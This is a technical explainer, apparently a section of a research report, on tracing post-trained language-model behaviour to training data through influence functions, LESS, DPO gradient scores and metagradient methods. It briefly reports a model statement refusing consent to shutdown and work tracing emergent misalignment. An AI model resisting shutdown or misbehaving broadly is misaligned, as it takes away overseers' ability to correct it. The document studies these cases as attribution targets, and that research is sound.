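Adam's running averages depend on earlier batches, so the same example can produce different updates at different times. With the usual settings, a new gradient enters the running average of gradients with a weight of only one tenth, and the rest of its effect is spread over later steps.

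### Influence functions

An older approach uses only the final trained weights, not the steps that led to them. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it from statistics into deep learning. The method estimates how the trained weights would change if one example counted slightly more.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible average loss over the *n* training examples. At that point, the examples' update directions cancel out and the weights stop moving. Giving *z* a little extra weight ε adds a push of ε*u*, and the weights shift until the other examples push back equally hard. For a small shift Δθ, that opposing push is *H*Δθ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting the two equal gives Δθ = ε*H*⁻¹*u*,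 and therefore

change in φ ≈ ε ∇φᵀ*H*⁻¹*u*

Removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*n*.

The only addition to TracIn is the inverse Hessian *H*⁻¹, which accounts for how changing the weights would affect the loss on the rest of the data. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, moving the weights that way would raise the loss on many examples, so the weights barely shift. In a flat direction, a small push moves them far. If the curvature in the two-weight model were 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, *H*⁻¹ would multiply the second coordinate by 10, and C would again score higher than A, 0.78 to 0.10. Adam produced the same numbers by adjusting for the typical size of the gradients instead of the curvature. The two corrections may differ in a real model.

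For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test image matched closely.

Post-training violates the assumptions behind the formula. A language model's loss has no single lowest point, and training stops well before the weights settle. Tülu 3's training, for example, makes two passes over the SFT data and one over the preference pairs. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since a model with seven billion weights would have a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries.

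### What EK-FAC approximates

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation feasible by replacing the Hessian with something much easier to invert. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, lay out the steps:

1. Replace *H* with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. Add a small constant to its diagonal (damping) so that an inverse always exists.
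2. Treat each layer of the network separately and ignore interactions between layers.
3. Within a layer, approximate the curvature by combining two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs.
4. Keep the directions that these two matrices define, but measure the curvature along each direction again from actual gradients.

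The third step reduces the number of matrix entries the most. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, the full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 16.8 million each. The version without the fourth step is called K-FAC.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion weights. Earlier work had found that influence functions in neural networks often fail to predict the result of retraining, and better describe how the model would shift if it stayed close to its trained weights. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this local response, but left open how well the response reflects real training.

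They also studied only pretrained models. One test case was an assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the top-ranked text was a passage from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. A fine-tuned model had written the statement, but the scores came from the pretrained model and its data, so the search could not have found a fine-tuning example even if one was responsible.

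### LESS

Several studies of post-training data use LESS, a version of TracIn for models fine-tuned with Adam. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, designed it for choosing training data. Given a few examples of a task, it picks the 5 percent of a large instruction dataset that should help most with that task. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model with LoRA on a random 5 percent of the data for four epochs (passes through the sample), and save a checkpoint after each. This warm-up also produces the running averages that Adam needs.
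2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate example's gradient with respect to the LoRA weights, and convert it into the update that Adam would make.
3. Shrink each update to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s. Such a random projection approximately preserves the dot products between vectors, up to a common scale.
4. Compute and shrink the average gradient of the target examples in the same way.
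5. At each checkpoint, take the cosine similarity between a candidate's update and the target gradient. This is their dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions. Multiply it by the learning rate and add up the results over the four checkpoints.

To trace refusal with LESS, an investigator would use refusals as the target examples. For a pool of about 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and storing them required 17.7 gigabytes. Ranking the whole pool for a new target then took less than a minute, so an investigator could reuse the stored gradients to trace hedging and flattery as well.

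Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores on three benchmarks. The model scored 46.0 when trained on a random 5 percent of the data, 49.3 on the 5 percent that LESS selected, and 49.6 on the full dataset. Using a single warm-up checkpoint lowered the LESS score from 49.3 to 47.8, while warming up on all of the data raised it to 50.5.

LESS takes its gradients from a short LoRA warm-up run on a sample of the data, not from the run that produced the model under investigation. This hardly matters for data selection, where any useful examples will do, but it is a problem for tracing, which has to identify the examples that influenced a particular run. Using the developers' own checkpoints brings the gradients closer to that run, but a checkpoint with only the weights lacks Adam's running averages. When Xia and colleagues skipped the warm-up and used the published Llama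 2 weights, they had to rely on plain gradients, and the score dropped to 46.2, about the same as random selection. The experiment changed both the checkpoint and the optimizer scaling, so it cannot show which of them caused the drop.

### The gradient of a preference pair

A preference pair has two answers, and DPO's loss combines them through a quantity called the margin:

*m* = [log *p*(chosen) − log *p*ref(chosen)] − [log *p*(rejected) − log *p*ref(rejected)]

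Here *p* is the probability under the model in training and *p*ref the probability under the fixed reference model. The margin is positive when training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to that of the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for a pair as

loss = −log σ(β*m*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

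The update direction follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −log σ(β*m*) with respect to *m* is −β σ(−β*m*). The reference model never changes, so its two terms have no gradient, and the gradient of *m* is the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Reversing the sign gives

*u* = β σ(−β*m*) × [∇log *p*(chosen) − ∇log *p*(rejected)]

The dot product with ∇φ then scores the pair:

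score = η × β σ(−β*m*) × [∇φ · ∇log *p*(chosen) − ∇φ · ∇log *p*(rejected)]

A preference pair needs a single score for both answers because DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen answer's. Suppose both answers refuse a request, the chosen one gently and the rejected one flatly, and the dot product with ∇φ is 0.28 for the chosen answer and 0.46 for the rejected one. SFT on the chosen answer would make the model refuse more, but DPO on the pair would make it refuse less, because 0.28 − 0.46 = −0.18. The same subtraction explains why section headings multiplied in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

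Features the two answers share tend to cancel in the subtraction. If both are in French or both discuss chemistry, those features push ∇log *p* in similar directions for both. A pair's score should therefore be less sensitive to topic than a single answer's, if the two answers differ mainly in the behavior under study.

### The effect of timing

The factor σ(−β*m*) depends on how far the model has already learned the pair. Rafailov and colleagues say it measures how wrongly the model orders the two answers, and they found that training without it could cause the model to degenerate.

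Tülu 3 used a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-probabilities by its length in tokens, with β = 5. The margin is then a difference between per-token averages, and the update divides each answer's gradient by that answer's length. The sigmoid weight changes with the margin as follows:

| Length-normalized margin | β*m* | Sigmoid weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
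| 0.4 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.02 |

At the start of DPO, the model is identical to the reference, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. Once a pair's margin reaches 0.4, its weight is about 0.12, and a step on it moves the model only about a quarter as far as it would have at the start, other things being equal. A pair can reach that margin before it is used in training, because earlier training on similar pairs has already moved the model toward the same preference. Identical pairs can therefore have quite different effects depending on when they appear in the run.

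Scores also depend on which checkpoint supplies the gradients. At the SFT checkpoint, all pairs have equal sigmoid weights, so the ranking reflects only the differences between their answers. At the final checkpoint, the pairs that the model learned most thoroughly have almost no weight, even if they did the most to change its behavior. Pairs that contradict the general trend have margins below zero and weights above 0.5, so a ranking from this checkpoint may highlight these pairs, which the model failed to learn.

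The same kind of score extends to reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before each update, they took the dot product between the gradient of each answer's PPO loss and the gradient of an ordinary SFT loss on reasoning that people had written or preferred. They discarded the answers with negative scores, and the resulting models did better than plain PPO in most comparisons on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. The two losses can be different functions because the derivation only requires a gradient for the update and a gradient for the measurement. The researchers computed the scores during the run, when they had both the sampled answers and the matching weights. An outside investigator would need the developer to have saved both.

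### The cost of scoring a real preference set

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) computed gradient alignments for about 209,000 preference pairs from OLMo 3's Instruct set. This took roughly 63 GPU-hours on H200s, or about one GPU-second per pair. A full DPO run on the same pairs took about 40 GPU-hours, so scoring every pair once took about one and a half times as long as training. Repeating the scoring at four checkpoints would take around 250 GPU-hours. Goodfire's adaptation of LESS to 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs took 128 H100-hours, a similar amount of GPU time per pair.

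DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, including the correct ones. To improve it, Dutulescu and colleagues compared the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of the chosen answer in the same pair and with the average gradient over all chosen answers. They reduced the penalty on tokens whose gradients aligned with these.

Two shortcuts made the pass practical. The first was to attach a small adapter, similar to LoRA, to the frozen SFT model and compute gradients only for the adapter's roughly 160 million weights, although the DPO run itself updated the whole model. The second was to use forward-mode differentiation, which avoids storing a gradient for each token. It starts from a chosen direction in weight space and computes how fast each token's log-probability changes along it. This gives the dot products between that direction and the gradients of all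 the answer's tokens in one pass.

These scores compare rejected tokens with chosen answers, so they do not trace any particular behavior. Replacing the chosen answers' direction with ∇φ would turn the same calculation into a token-by-token attribution of φ with similar compute. Some evidence suggests that the alignments contain useful information at this scale. With a very small β, models averaged 47.8 over eleven benchmarks when trained with the gradient-based weights, 45.7 when every rejected token had the same average weight, and 44.5 when the weights were random.

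### Length and gradient size

The loss for an SFT example is usually an average over the tokens of its answer. Gradients of different tokens point in different directions and partly cancel, so long answers tend to have smaller gradients than short ones. Xia and colleagues found that plain dot products strongly favored short examples and selected markedly worse examples overall. This bias could easily mislead a search for the causes of refusal, because many refusals are only a sentence or two long and would rank high partly because they are short.

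Unusual examples cause a related problem. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions earlier findings that some outliers have such large gradients that TracIn overestimates their influence. A few surprising tokens can also dominate the gradient of a single answer. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a token's gradient at the model's output layer has a total size of 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, so a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 1 and one with a probability of 0.99 contributes 0.02.

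LESS deals with both problems by using cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the size of the gradients. In the two-weight example with SGD, the cosines are 0.87 for A and 0.89 for C, so this change alone puts C ahead.

But the size of a gradient is also informative. An example that the model already fits well hardly changes the model, and Koh and Liang showed on digit images that leaving out the factor that accounts for this overstates the influence of many training examples. For a preference pair, the sigmoid weight multiplies the whole gradient, so dividing by the gradient's length cancels the weight. Two pairs with weights of 0.5 and 0.02 but otherwise identical gradients get the same cosine, although the first would move the model 25 times as far.

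The optimizer is harder to correct for. The simple formula would be accurate if developers trained with SGD, but Xia and colleagues found that instruction tuning with SGD gave significantly worse models. LESS approximates Adam's scaling with averages from its warm-up run, while the standard influence function leaves the optimizer out.

### A controlled evaluation

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the examples that influence functions rank highest contain the property a model needed to learn. They selected a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence that contained it from the training text. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. They tested attribution only on questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, which is good evidence that the knowledge came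 from the removed sentences.

The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each question was a pair of sentences that differed only in the property, such as "There are few cars" and the ungrammatical "There are all cars". For each training sentence, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted its influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

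They compared three methods. GradSim uses plain gradient similarity with no correction for curvature. TrackStar estimates curvature from the way the gradients vary together, and K-FAC uses the layer-by-layer approximation. All three worked on compressed gradients scaled to equal length. The table shows the highest share that any of the three reached with the largest models:

| Property | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
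|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on general text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25, the word-matching formula, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly and tied with the best gradient method on word order in questions, but fell behind on everything else.

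Many of the sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. For example, the model could learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee". The relation was looser for facts. In the Wikipedia model, only 19 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 percent mentioned just one. Some sentences in these groups were among the 22 percent that were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to equal length, which is the usual remedy for a different length bias but inflates the importance of a single name in a very short text.

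The subtraction also mattered because, for reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant ones. This supports defining φ as a difference between two answers when tracing refusal or sycophancy.

The evaluation used small models, one random seed and pretraining data, so its percentages and the advantage of curvature corrections may not carry over to post-training. Sindlinger and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments in which EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity often performed alike. They deliberately chose properties that a model probably learns from specific sentences, but the factual cases were still hard to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the facts by less than four percentage points, because the models could often pick the right answer from other evidence. Refusal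 and sycophancy may be even harder to isolate, since thousands of loosely related examples can push a model toward them.

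## Can a whole post-training run be differentiated from end to end?

A whole post-training run can in principle be differentiated from end to end. The compute also looks feasible for a DPO stage, although nobody appears to have published such a calculation for a complete Tülu or OLMo stage. Differentiating through the run could improve accuracy, because TracIn leaves out an example's effect on later steps and EK-FAC uses only the final weights. Trajectory methods follow the run's successive updates, so they can include these later effects. The most exact ones compute the metagradient, which is the derivative of the trained model's φ with respect to the data weights.

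### How a small change travels through SGD

Suppose one example counts slightly more at some step. The update then leaves the model's weights a small distance δ from where they would have been. At the next step the gradient comes from the shifted weights, so it differs from the original gradient by about *H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian of that batch's loss. SGD subtracts η times the gradient, and the shift becomes

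δ − η*H*δ = (*I* − η*H*)δ

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the shift by a factor of the same form.

Later training can erase an example's effect or amplify it. In a model with one weight and a learning rate of 0.1, an example might shift the weight by 0.01. If the curvature of the loss is 1, each later step multiplies the shift by 0.9, so ten steps reduce it to 0.0035 and fifty to 0.00005. If the curvature is −0.5, each step multiplies the shift by 1.05, so it exceeds 0.11 after fifty steps.

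Multiplying all the factors together gives the example's score:

score(*z*) = η ∇φᵀ *F*ₙ ⋯ *F*₂*F*₁ *u*, with *F*ᵢ = *I* − ηᵢ*H*ᵢ

Here *u* is the example's update direction, *F*ᵢ belongs to the *i*-th step after the one that used the example, and ∇φ is evaluated at the final weights. Hara and colleagues proposed this score in 2019, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls it SGD-influence.

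The factors account for some of the redundancy that TracIn misses. If an early preference pair is removed from a DPO run, later pairs that teach the same preference start with smaller margins. Their sigmoid weights are then larger, so they change the model more and partly compensate for the missing pair. *H* captures this compensation because it measures how later gradients change when the weights change.

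### What AdamW adds

AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Its state consists of the weights θ and Adam's two running averages, *m* for gradients and *v* for squared gradients. Leaving out one example disturbs all three:

1. The batch gradient *g* changes by a small amount δ*g*, the example's share of it.
2. The average *m* changes by (1 − β₁)δ*g*, and *v* changes by 2(1 − β₂)*g*δ*g*, entry by entry. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages forget.
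3. The weights shift because both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's update have changed.
4. At the next step the shifted weights change the new gradient by *H*δθ. This change enters both averages, which also still carry part of the earlier disturbance.

Ignoring a few small constants, each step turns the old shift in the weights into

(1 − ηλ)δθ − η[δ*m*/√*v* − *m*δ*v*/(2*v*√*v*)]

where λ is the strength of the shrinking. The last term has no counterpart in SGD. An example whose gradient agrees with the rest of its batch raises *v*, which shortens later steps on the same weights, including steps on unrelated examples.

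Deng and colleagues derived a score called AdamW-influence from these equations and compared it with SGD-influence on models they trained with AdamW. They left one example out of one update, finished the run, and measured how much the loss on a validation example changed. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
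|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The Llama rows are the closest to post-training, since Alpaca is a set of instructions with answers. Using the right optimizer raised the correlation by at least 74 percent in each row, but the learning rate mattered even more. AdamW-influence did worse at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ than SGD-influence did at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

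These correlations concern the effect of one example at one step and are not LDS values. That effect is far smaller than the effect of removing 1 percent of the data.

### Running the calculation backward

Following the examples forward would take a separate pass for each one. Working backward from φ gives the scores of all the examples in one pass, for the same reason that ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient for all of a model's weights at once. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, does this with an algorithm called REPLAY:

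1. Train the model and compute the gradient of φ with respect to the final state, meaning the weights and both of Adam's averages. Call this gradient Δ.
2. Go back one step, and load the state and the batch from just before that update.
3. Compute how the data weight of each example in the batch affected the next state, and take the dot product with Δ. This is the example's score for that step.
4. Replace Δ with the gradient of φ with respect to the earlier state.
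5. Repeat to the start of the run, and add up each example's scores over all the steps that used it.

The result is the exact slope of φ for every example. The update contains a gradient, so differentiating it takes second derivatives. The program needs only the product of the Hessian and one vector, not the full Hessian, and that product takes a small multiple of the compute for an ordinary gradient.

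The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order, which makes storage a problem. A model with 7 billion weights has a state of 21 billion numbers, or 84 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and few people could store thousands of them. REPLAY saves a few states and recreates each of the others by training again from the nearest earlier one. It can, for example, save the state at the midpoint, apply the same procedure to the second half, and then do the same for the first half. For a run of *T* steps, this takes about log *T* stored states and *T* + *T* log *T* training steps.

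The base of the logarithm depends on how finely the procedure divides the run. Splitting each stretch into 13 parts instead of two reduces the number of levels for a 2,100-step run from about eleven to three, but requires storing about three dozen states. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, the procedure in practice takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) includes the first open-source implementation of MAGIC. It also includes a second storage strategy, in which compute grows only linearly with the number of training steps and storage grows with the square root of that number. For a 2,100-step run, a program using this strategy could save every 46th state, then rerun one 46-step stretch at a time.

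REPLAY requires a deterministic run, because a recreated state must match the original. The run must also be smooth, meaning that a small change to the data weights changes the slope only a little. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the attribution after a few hundred training steps was enough to fix this. Post-training starts from a fully pretrained model, so it probably has an advantage here.

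Differentiating through Adam requires a further adjustment because the slope of √*v* becomes infinite as *v* approaches zero. Implementations add a small constant under the root. Standard AdamW has no constant there, so even a perfect replay would give the derivatives of a slightly altered recipe.

### One measurement or many

The compute MAGIC needs depends on the number of target measurements, not the number of prompts. Differentiation is linear, so the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. To trace refusal over 300 prompts, an investigator averages their φ values, computes the gradient of that average, and runs one backward pass. A second measurement, such as sycophancy, requires another backward pass.

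On an image classifier, one measurement took Ilyas and Engstrom 15 minutes on a single GPU, while EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long. But EK-FAC takes about as long for a thousand measurements as for one, so its time per measurement falls as the number grows.

The average can include a judge's verdicts, through a workaround that Quirke and colleagues borrow from reinforcement learning. The investigator samples several answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The target measurement weights each answer's log-probability by how its score compares with those of the other answers to the same prompt. Quirke and colleagues report that Jaburi and colleagues used such a measurement to trace emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Filtering the training data by the resulting attribution scores reduced the misalignment at least as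 much as filtering with WildGuard.

An average hides differences between prompts, however. Refusals of medical questions and refusals of hacking requests may come from different examples, and separating them with MAGIC would take one pass per prompt. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to recover the scores for many prompts from fewer passes. Each prompt has an unknown list of scores, one for every training example, and a single pass can return any weighted sum of these lists. The procedure is as follows:

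1. Choose a weighting of the prompts and run one backward pass, which returns the corresponding sum of lists.
2. Treat that sum as a small change to the data weights, and use forward-mode differentiation to compute how the trained model would move. The dot product of this movement with a prompt's gradient shows how far the prompt's own list overlaps with the sum.
3. Approximate each prompt's list by the closest combination of the sums collected so far.
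4. Choose the next weighting to cover what the earlier ones missed.

Chen and colleagues offer two rules for choosing the weightings. MAGE minimizes the total error in the scores, so prompts with large scores dominate. SPELL gives all prompts equal importance, which suits predicting retraining results. They tested the rules using 500 measurements and a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 chunks of children's stories. Fifty passes with SPELL gave an average LDS of 0.39, compared with 0.32 for random weightings and 0.27 for using the passes on 50 individual measurements. A hundred passes gave 0.55, and all 500 gave 0.995.

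Sketching therefore saves compute but loses considerable accuracy. It would help with a first survey of which prompts share causes. For one behavior with a fixed set of test prompts, the single averaged pass takes less compute and is exact.

### Accuracy on fine-tuning runs

The published experiment most like an SFT stage used Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned it with LoRA on three instruction datasets and measured its loss on questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. They then retrained it with random sets of 1 percent of the data removed, and MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the retrained models' losses. The two earlier methods they tested, one of them EK-FAC, did no better than guessing.

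MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which LDS does not test. The earlier methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot. An investigator who wants to know how many examples to remove needs predictions with the right scale.

Quirke and colleagues checked their implementation by fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText and retraining it 400 times. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, against 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. SOURCE, which approximates the run by dividing it into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each, reached 0.387. These results suggest that approximating the trajectory gives only a modest part of the benefit of differentiating through the full run.

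Accuracy tends to fall as more data is removed, because the scores are a linear approximation and the true effect is not linear. Chen and colleagues found that MAGIC's LDS on an image classifier dropped from 0.91 with 1 percent of the data removed to 0.78 with 5 percent removed. In their fine-tuning experiment it stayed above 0.99 at both levels, which is encouraging for post-training. But these removals were random, and the approximation is less reliable for the similar examples at the top of a ranking.

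The largest model in this work has 7 billion weights, about the size of OLMo 3 7B. Quirke and colleagues started from a model whose pretraining data had been filtered to exclude hazardous biology, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of biosecurity texts. The run took about 1,000 steps, with batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They used MAGIC to score each token for its effect on a biosecurity exam, removed the top 10 percent, and retrained. The loss on the exam rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10 percent. The experiment shows that the calculation is practical at this scale with LoRA and that the top-ranked tokens affected the exam loss more than random ones. Without an LDS, it doesn't show how accurate the scores were overall.

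### Where long runs break down

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) used Bergson in *MathaMAGICal* to test MAGIC on models that learn a skill from scratch. They trained models with 86 and 152 million weights on an equal mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The target measurement was the loss on problems that add and then multiply, an order that never occurred in training.

Attribution failed over the full 30,518-step 86M run. The gradient Δ grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each backward step, which compounds to a factor of around 10⁵⁹ over the whole run. The largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸, so about 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Lee and colleagues then capped the size of Δ during the backward pass, which left the training unchanged. This made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another.

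Each of those values is based on 12 retrained models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The growth is stronger evidence, because if a tiny change to the data weights grows that much, the linear approximation holds only for changes far smaller than removing an example, and more precise arithmetic would not help.

Attribution worked much better over shorter stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took checkpoints of the 152M model from before, during and after it learned the skill, trained for 100 more steps from each, and attributed only that 100-step window. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the one where the skill first appeared. A plain dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint scored 0.21 or less in the windows where they tested it. With the 86M model and 256 sequences per batch, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100-step windows, 0.28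 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400.

Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in small image networks, where errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between an example and the end of the run. They also derived a formula that estimates the error of each example's score without retraining. Its estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so it could help an investigator decide which scores to trust.

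Even accurate scores applied only to the run they were computed for. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings of which blocks mattered most were nearly unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09.

Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 percent of blocks. The model solved none of the 200 test problems when all the worked examples were deleted, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was deleted. In a post-training run, conclusions about a whole source, such as Tülu 3's safety data, may also hold across seeds even if the ranking of individual examples does not.

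### Is post-training small enough?

A search in December 2026 found no end-to-end metagradient run on a complete Tülu or OLMo stage, though it could have missed one. Deng and colleagues came close in one respect, in that they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on Tülu 3's SFT data and used AdamW-influence over the whole reference run to select examples. But their model was an eighth the size of Tülu 3 8B, and they aimed to lower the loss rather than explain a behavior.

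Zhang and colleagues used batches of 32 for both SFT and DPO when they repeated OLMo 3's post-training. At that batch size, one pass over 260,000 preference pairs takes about 8,100 steps. Two passes over 2.15 million SFT examples take about 134,000 steps, or fewer if the training program packs several short examples into one sequence.

The next table shows the compute for one training run multiplied by three to five. The Tülu 3 figures come from Ai2. The OLMo 3 DPO figure scales up the 40 GPU-hours that Dutulescu and colleagues needed for 209,000 pairs, and the OLMo 3 SFT figure assumes the same compute per example as in Tülu 3.

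| Stage | Steps | One training run (GPU-hours) | One target measurement (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 2,100 | 80 | 240–400 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 8,100 | about 50 | 150–250 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 14,700 | 192 | 580–960 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, SFT | up to 134,000 | about 440 | 1,300–2,200 |

A machine with eight GPUs could finish one measurement of the OLMo 3 DPO stage in about a day. This estimate is rough, and the measurement could take much longer, because MAGIC's published language-model runs used LoRA or small models, and 32-bit arithmetic, which Quirke and colleagues used, is slower than the lower precision common in large training runs. Storage is manageable, since with the square-root strategy the 8,100 steps require about 90 saved states, or 7.6 terabytes, plus up to another 7.6 terabytes for the stretch that the program is replaying. LoRA would make the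 states much smaller, but the scores would then describe a LoRA run. Someone would also have to add DPO to Bergson, whose listed losses cover next-token prediction and reinforcement learning but not preference pairs.

The accuracy of the scores is less certain than the feasibility of computing them. Even the shortest of these stages has far more steps than the windows that failed. But the growth of a disturbance also depends on the learning rate, which can be far lower in post-training. A rough measure that combines the two is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, so the sum limits how far the weights can move. If the curvature stays similar, the sum also determines how much a disturbance grows.

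The 100-step windows that worked used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the rates summed over all steps came to 0.02. The 400-step window that failed had a sum of 0.08. Zhang and colleagues' DPO run decayed from a peak of 1 × 10⁻⁶, so its sum is only about 0.004. Their SFT run peaked at 8 × 10⁻⁵. If the rate averaged half of that, the sum over 134,000 steps is about 5, and it would still be about 0.27 even if packing reduced the steps twentyfold.

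By this measure, the DPO stage is well inside the range where MAGIC worked, and the SFT stage is far outside it. The comparison assumes that a 7B model's loss curves about as sharply as that of a model one-fiftieth its size, which nobody has checked. Deng and colleagues' results for Llama are another reason for caution. The peak DPO learning rate lies between the two lower rates in their table, where the correlations were 0.342 and 0.665. Their test of single examples was harder than LDS, but rankings of individual pairs from a DPO run of this length might still be unreliable.

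A successful calculation would explain the run that the investigator differentiated, which may not be Ai2's. Reproducing a released model exactly requires the original batch order and arithmetic that gives identical results on different hardware. Without both, the investigator gets a different model trained with the same recipe, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that its ranking of individual pairs could be quite different. Averaging the scores over five seeds would describe the recipe instead of one model, but would take roughly 750 to 1,250 GPU-hours for the OLMo 3 DPO stage.

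Connecting the stages is possible in theory. A backward pass through DPO ends with the gradient of φ with respect to the SFT model's weights, and a backward pass through SFT can start from that gradient. The SFT model is also the fixed reference in the DPO loss, so the calculation has to include the reference's effect on every pair's margin. The combined pass would score each SFT example by its effect on the model after DPO, but it would have all the problems of a backward pass through the long SFT run.

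Reinforcement learning breaks the chain of derivatives because the model samples its own training answers, and a small change in its weights either leaves a sampled answer unchanged or replaces it with a different one. An investigator could hold the sampled answers fixed and differentiate the updates, but this would miss how earlier training affected which answers the model sampled.

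## What do activation probes and language-model judges offer in place of gradients?

Activation probes and language-model judges rank training examples without computing gradients. A probe scores an example by the activations it produces in the model. A judge is another language model that reads the example and rates it. Most published work on the Ai2 pipelines uses one of these methods, partly because both are easy to run on a full dataset. Neither estimates how the model would behave after retraining without an example, so their rankings need to be tested by retraining as much as gradient rankings do.

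### Building a probe

As a language model reads text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in OLMo 2 7B. Averaging these lists over the tokens of an answer gives one vector for the whole answer. Goodfire used such vectors to rank the OLMo 2 preference data:

1. Collect prompts on which the behavior changed during DPO. Goodfire used 150 harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered.
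2. Run both models' answers through the SFT checkpoint and take the average activations at layer 20. Subtract the vector for the SFT model's answer from the vector for the DPO model's answer, and average the differences over all the prompts. The result is the behavior vector *b*.
3. Run both answers of each preference pair through the same checkpoint, and subtract the rejected answer's vector from the chosen answer's to get *d*.
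4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity of *b* and *d*.

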